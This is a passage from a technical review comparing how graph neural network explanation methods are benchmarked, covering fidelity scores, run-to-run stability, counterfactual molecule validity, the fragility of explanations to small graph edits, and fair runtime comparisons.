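| Node in a cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Explainers also have an advantage in tests when they are given the size of the answer. In tests on houses, researchers usually keep the top six edges because a house has six, but nobody knows the right number for a real graph, and the choice greatly affects the result. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer found 51 per cent of the house when it kept six edges and 82 per cent when it kept 20.

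Cutting an explanation down to a fixed size can also change the network's prediction. On BA-Shapes, the network assigned the final subgraph a different class from the original graph for 19 per cent of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18 per cent of PGExplainer's. For nodes at the top of the house motifs, this happened with 66 per cent of GNNExplainer's explanations. Running the network once on the final subgraph detects these failures, which a motif test does not.

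### What a fidelity score depends on

Fidelity scores depend heavily on the size of the explanation. Giving every explainer the same number of edges makes the comparison fair within one dataset, but not between datasets. Ten edges are half the edges in an average MUTAG molecule, but a tenth of those in an average graph from IMDB-B, a dataset that links actors who appeared in the same films. Kosan and colleagues found that removing up to ten edges changed the predicted class less often in datasets with larger graphs, as expected regardless of explanation quality.

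A larger explanation isn't always better either. In the same tests, adding edges to PGExplainer's explanations on MUTAG sometimes made them less likely to preserve the class, because an edge's effect depends on which other edges are present.

The score also depends on whether it measures the probability of the predicted class or the true class. Suppose a network with two classes is right 80 per cent of the time, and removing each explanation lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.5. Fidelity+ is then 0.5 for the predicted class. For the true class, it is 0.5 when the network is right and −0.5 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.3. The true-class score is lower for the same explanations because it also reflects the network's accuracy. The predicted class is the right choice for learning why the network made its predictions, including the wrong ones.

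Nerini and colleagues avoid choosing a size in advance by deleting edges one at a time, starting with the explainer's highest-ranked edge, until the predicted class changes or they have deleted 100. They then repeat the deletions in random orders. Their main measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than a random order. A random explainer should score about 0.5, although ties count against the explainer and can lower its score. As with ordinary fidelity, the deletions can produce off-distribution inputs, which remains a problem.

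### Random explanations on nine real datasets

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, tested seven explainers and two kinds of random explanation on nine real datasets, including citation networks, molecules and credit records. They kept the top 25 per cent of a target node's features or edges and measured how much the output changed, averaged over the node and slightly altered copies of it. They call this average change unfaithfulness, so lower scores are better.

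| Explanation | Credit records | Citations (ogbn-arxiv) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.586 |
| Random features | 0.098 | 0.529 |
| Plain gradients | 0.092 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.528 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.260 |

GNNExplainer performed almost the same as random edges on both datasets, and plain gradients did little better than random features. GraphMask was the best method on credit records and the worst on citations, so neither dataset alone would have given a reliable ranking.

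Agarwal and colleagues report that random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most of the nine datasets, but at least one explainer beat random edges on each of the two datasets in the table. The table also mixes explainers that select edges with explainers that select features. On credit records, hiding random features moved the output five times as far as hiding random edges, so explainers that select edges have an easier task there. Comparing each method with random explanations of the same kind is therefore fairer than comparing all the methods in one list.

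The study also covers fairness. If a network treats a protected group differently, a good explanation should reproduce that difference. Unfaithful explanations tended to misrepresent it, with a correlation of 0.87 between unfaithfulness and error in representing the difference.

### GNNX-Bench: repeated runs, noise and new architectures

Kosan and colleagues compared seven explainers that look for sufficient subgraphs and four that look for counterfactuals, mostly on a three-layer GCN. No method won on every dataset. For sufficient subgraphs, they recommend GNNExplainer or RCExplainer. RCExplainer comes from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* and can look for both kinds of explanation.

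They then ran each explainer three times on the same GNN with different random seeds and compared the top ten edges. The Jaccard similarity is the number of edges that two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. The "chance" column below is a rough calculation of the similarity between two random sets of ten edges in an average-sized graph.

| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
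|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.95–0.97 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.35 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.20 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.71–0.75 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.71–0.94 |
| PROTEINS | 73 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.85–0.91 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.06 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.70–0.75 |

GNNExplainer's high similarity on AIDS is weak evidence that it is stable, because ten edges are most of an average graph there. On IMDB-B, its explanations from two runs typically share only about three of their ten edges. Yet the explanations preserved the predicted class about equally often in every run. A single run shows only one explanation per prediction, but Kosan and colleagues conclude from these results that many predictions have several of similar quality.

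Nerini and colleagues report a stability of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1 for GNNExplainer's edge scores, which seems to contradict this, but they compare whole lists of scores rather than the top ten edges. If every edge had nearly the same score, random variation of 6 per cent would still give a stability of about 0.96, although the top ten edges would agree only by chance. The Jaccard similarity is more relevant to someone who sees only the top edges.

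Kosan and colleagues also added random edges to the graphs. The explanations from PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which train on many graphs, changed less than those from GNNExplainer. This doesn't show that they are more accurate, since an explainer that always selected the same kind of bond would be perfectly stable whether or not that bond mattered to the prediction.

Changing the GNN from a GCN to another architecture lowered the agreement further for most methods. RCExplainer's similarity on PROTEINS fell from at least 0.85 between seeds to about 0.4 between architectures. Two networks can reach the same prediction for different reasons, so this drop isn't necessarily a fault. For GNNExplainer, however, the similarity between architectures was at most 0.07 lower than between seeds. Most of the disagreement comes from its own randomness, so its explanations can hardly show whether two networks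 work differently.

In a final test, Kosan and colleagues removed the explanations from all graphs and trained a new GNN on what was left. The new GNN was often nearly as accurate as the original, which they interpret as evidence that explainers miss the real cause of the predictions. But it may have learned a cue that the original didn't use, so the test mainly shows that the data contain redundant cues.

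### Whether counterfactuals are possible molecules

A counterfactual explanation is only useful as advice if the changed graph could exist. Molecules are almost always in one piece, so Kosan and colleagues counted how many counterfactual molecules were still connected. Tan and colleagues' method, CF², combines the search for sufficient and counterfactual explanations, but in this test it searched only for counterfactuals.

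| Dataset | RCExplainer: expected | RCExplainer: found | CF²: expected | CF²: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 233 | 70 | 207 | 0 |
| AIDS | 17.6 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| MUTAG | 11 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The shortfall was statistically significant on the first two datasets. It follows almost directly from the search for the smallest change, because RCExplainer usually deletes one bond, and deleting any bond outside a ring splits the molecule. Being connected is only a minimum requirement, since a connected graph can still give an atom too many bonds.

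The explainers often found no counterfactual. RCExplainer, the best overall, failed to change the prediction for 40 per cent of molecules in Mutagenicity and 91 per cent in AIDS. The smallest change also wasn't always the most useful. For one mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer deleted a single bond and CF² deleted three, but the chemists whom Kosan and colleagues consulted preferred CF²'s deletions because they removed the whole NO₂ group.

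### Later comparisons and the older rankings

In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) argued that tests on a few simple synthetic datasets had led to conclusions of limited scope. They proposed a common framework for evaluating explainers that uses real graphs and combines the two fidelity measures into one score. Nerini and colleagues cite it among the earlier comparisons in which gradient methods were highly faithful, and they found the same.

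Nerini and colleagues produced about two million explanations for two-layer GCNs and GATs on ten classification and regression tasks for nodes and edges. The table gives their edge classification results, averaged over three datasets.

| Method | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
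| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 12.43 |

The large gap between saliency and input × gradient on edges probably arises because common implementations of saliency take the absolute value of the gradient. Multiplying by the input makes no difference for an unweighted edge, whose input is 1. But taking the absolute value also gives a high rank to edges that oppose the prediction, and deleting those edges raises the output, which lowers saliency's score. Keeping the sign would correct this without adding computing time.

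These results weaken GNNX-Bench's recommendation of GNNExplainer, at least for edges. GNNX-Bench compared only perturbation methods, so a gradient method couldn't have won. It also measured whether an explanation by itself preserves the class, which is close to what GNNExplainer optimises. Pertinence measures the effect of removals, so GNNExplainer could do reasonably well on GNNX-Bench's measure and poorly on pertinence. GNNExplainer did better on features than on edges, with a pertinence of 0.90 for node classification.

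The 2026 results also conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that gradient methods are unfaithful. The two tests again measure different things, since Agarwal and colleagues kept the selected parts and Nerini and colleagues removed them. The older study also didn't test input × gradient.

The new comparison leaves out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and all Shapley methods, because Nerini and colleagues required an open-source licence and scores for both edges and features. It also omits RCExplainer, so it doesn't test that method's lead in GNNX-Bench. GraphMask's time of 12 seconds suggests that Nerini and colleagues fitted it to each prediction separately, which its designers had found much worse than training it once on many predictions. The code for the comparison is proprietary, which makes the results harder to check.

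### When small changes to a graph alter the explanation

Two studies from 2024 show that someone can substantially change an explanation without changing the predicted class. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) changed only two edges per graph and never deleted an edge of the original explanation. On MUTAG, well-chosen changes replaced 65 to 70 per cent of the edges in explanations from GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT. On a large network of products, they replaced 32 to 42 per cent.

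Part of this instability does not depend on which edges are changed. Two random changes replaced 26 to 45 per cent of the explanation on MUTAG, including 35 per cent for GNNExplainer. The GNNX-Bench results imply that about 27 per cent of GNNExplainer's top ten edges differ between two runs on an unchanged molecule. The studies used different settings, but a fair estimate of the damage needs this kind of baseline.

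Li, Geisler and colleagues measured agreement with planted motifs instead. Changing three to seven edges on average lowered the Jaccard similarity between PGExplainer's explanations and the correct ones by 0.09 to 0.27, and on one dataset it fell from 0.64 to 0.38. The predicted class changed for at most 0.2 per cent of nodes. Changes chosen to mislead PGExplainer also misled other explainers. On the same dataset, GNNExplainer's similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

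Fifteen random changes had almost no effect in this study, but they could fall anywhere in the graph, so most were probably outside the target's computation graph. When random changes were made close to the target, the explanations changed drastically, and the predicted class changed for 16 to 27 per cent of nodes.

Neither study proves that the new explanations were wrong. In the second study, the probability of the predicted class changed by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so the network may have reached the same class for partly different reasons. If so, a good explainer should give a different explanation. Measuring overlap with the old explanation can't distinguish this from a failure of the explainer, but a fidelity test on the changed graph could.

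The results still matter for anyone who uses explanations as evidence. Li, Pang and colleagues give the example of a social network in which a GNN flags an account as malicious. If the account's owner has added links to ordinary users, the explanation may identify those users as the reason, and an investigator could wrongly suspect them. When people can edit their own part of the graph, an explanation is a reason to look more closely at the accounts it identifies, but it doesn't prove that they did anything wrong.

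Rerunning the explanation method with new seeds and small random edits to the graph near the target can identify edges that appear in an explanation only by chance. This protects less against deliberate changes to the graph, which could produce the same misleading explanation every time.

### Why runtime comparisons are often unfair

Reported running times vary widely, even for the same method and dataset. Kosan and colleagues needed about 26.5 hours to run SubgraphX on 435 molecules from Mutagenicity, or 219 seconds per molecule. Lu and colleagues measured 420 seconds. A new method's speedup over SubgraphX could therefore appear almost twice as large with one of these times as the baseline than with the other.

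Several differences can produce a speed-up that has little to do with the method:

- **Training time.** PGExplainer's speed-up of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer leaves it out.
- **Sample budgets.** Using a tenth as many samples accounts for most of SubgraphX's 11-fold speed-up over its unrestricted version.
- **The size of the input.** Running GNNExplainer on all of Cora involves more than 60 times as many edges as the average computation graph in Akkas's sample, although a GPU reduces the effect on running time.
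- **Hardware and batching.** Batching alone made GNNShap 77 times faster on Cora.

These factors multiply. Suppose a new method takes 1 second and an old one takes 100. If the old method used ten times as many samples, a graph that took twice as long to process and a GPU that was five times slower, these differences account for the whole 100-fold speed-up.

A reader can check a claimed speed-up with a few questions:

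1. Does the time include training, and over how many explanations is it spread?
2. How many forward passes did each method use, and how good were its explanations with that number?
3. Did all methods run on the same computation graphs, with the same batching and hardware?
4. Did they produce the same kind of explanation, at the same size?
5. If a method gives different answers on different runs, does the time cover enough runs for a stable result?
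6. Did the comparison include a signed gradient method, which takes about two passes?

The answer to the fifth question can change the result considerably. Nerini and colleagues advise running GNNExplainer several times before relying on its scores. Five runs at 1.75 seconds each take almost 9 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for input × gradient, which produces identical scores on every run.

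### Do slower methods earn their cost?

In the tests by Nerini and colleagues, slower methods mostly did not produce better explanations. GNNExplainer took about 90 times as long as input × gradient and had lower pertinence for both edges and features. Integrated gradients took about 36 times as long when classifying edges and gained at most 0.01. Correcting for hardware or training time wouldn't reverse these results, because the slower methods weren't clearly better.

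The case for Shapley methods is stronger, but they have not been compared with signed gradients for individual edges, which would settle it. On Cora, GNNShap had nearly twice the Fidelity+ of saliency and took about 19 times as long to compute, but saliency's edge scores there were only averages of node scores. Signed edge gradients would have been a stronger baseline and just as fast.

There is also too little independent evidence to judge SubgraphX. It requires so much computation that Kosan and colleagues could run it only on their test graphs, and they call the resulting retraining scores unreliable.

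Fitting an explainer to each prediction may be worthwhile when graphs differ from those an amortised explainer was trained on. *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls individually fitted methods inefficient but uses their fidelity as the target for amortised explainers on unfamiliar graphs. Kosan and colleagues likewise attribute GNNExplainer's success at preserving the class to its fitting each graph separately.

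Slower methods can help most where gradients are known to fail, such as when a molecule has two interchangeable NO₂ groups. Average scores over a whole dataset don't show how often such failures occur. A more informative benchmark would group predictions by whether they depend on redundant or joint effects, then compare the methods within each group at equal computing time.
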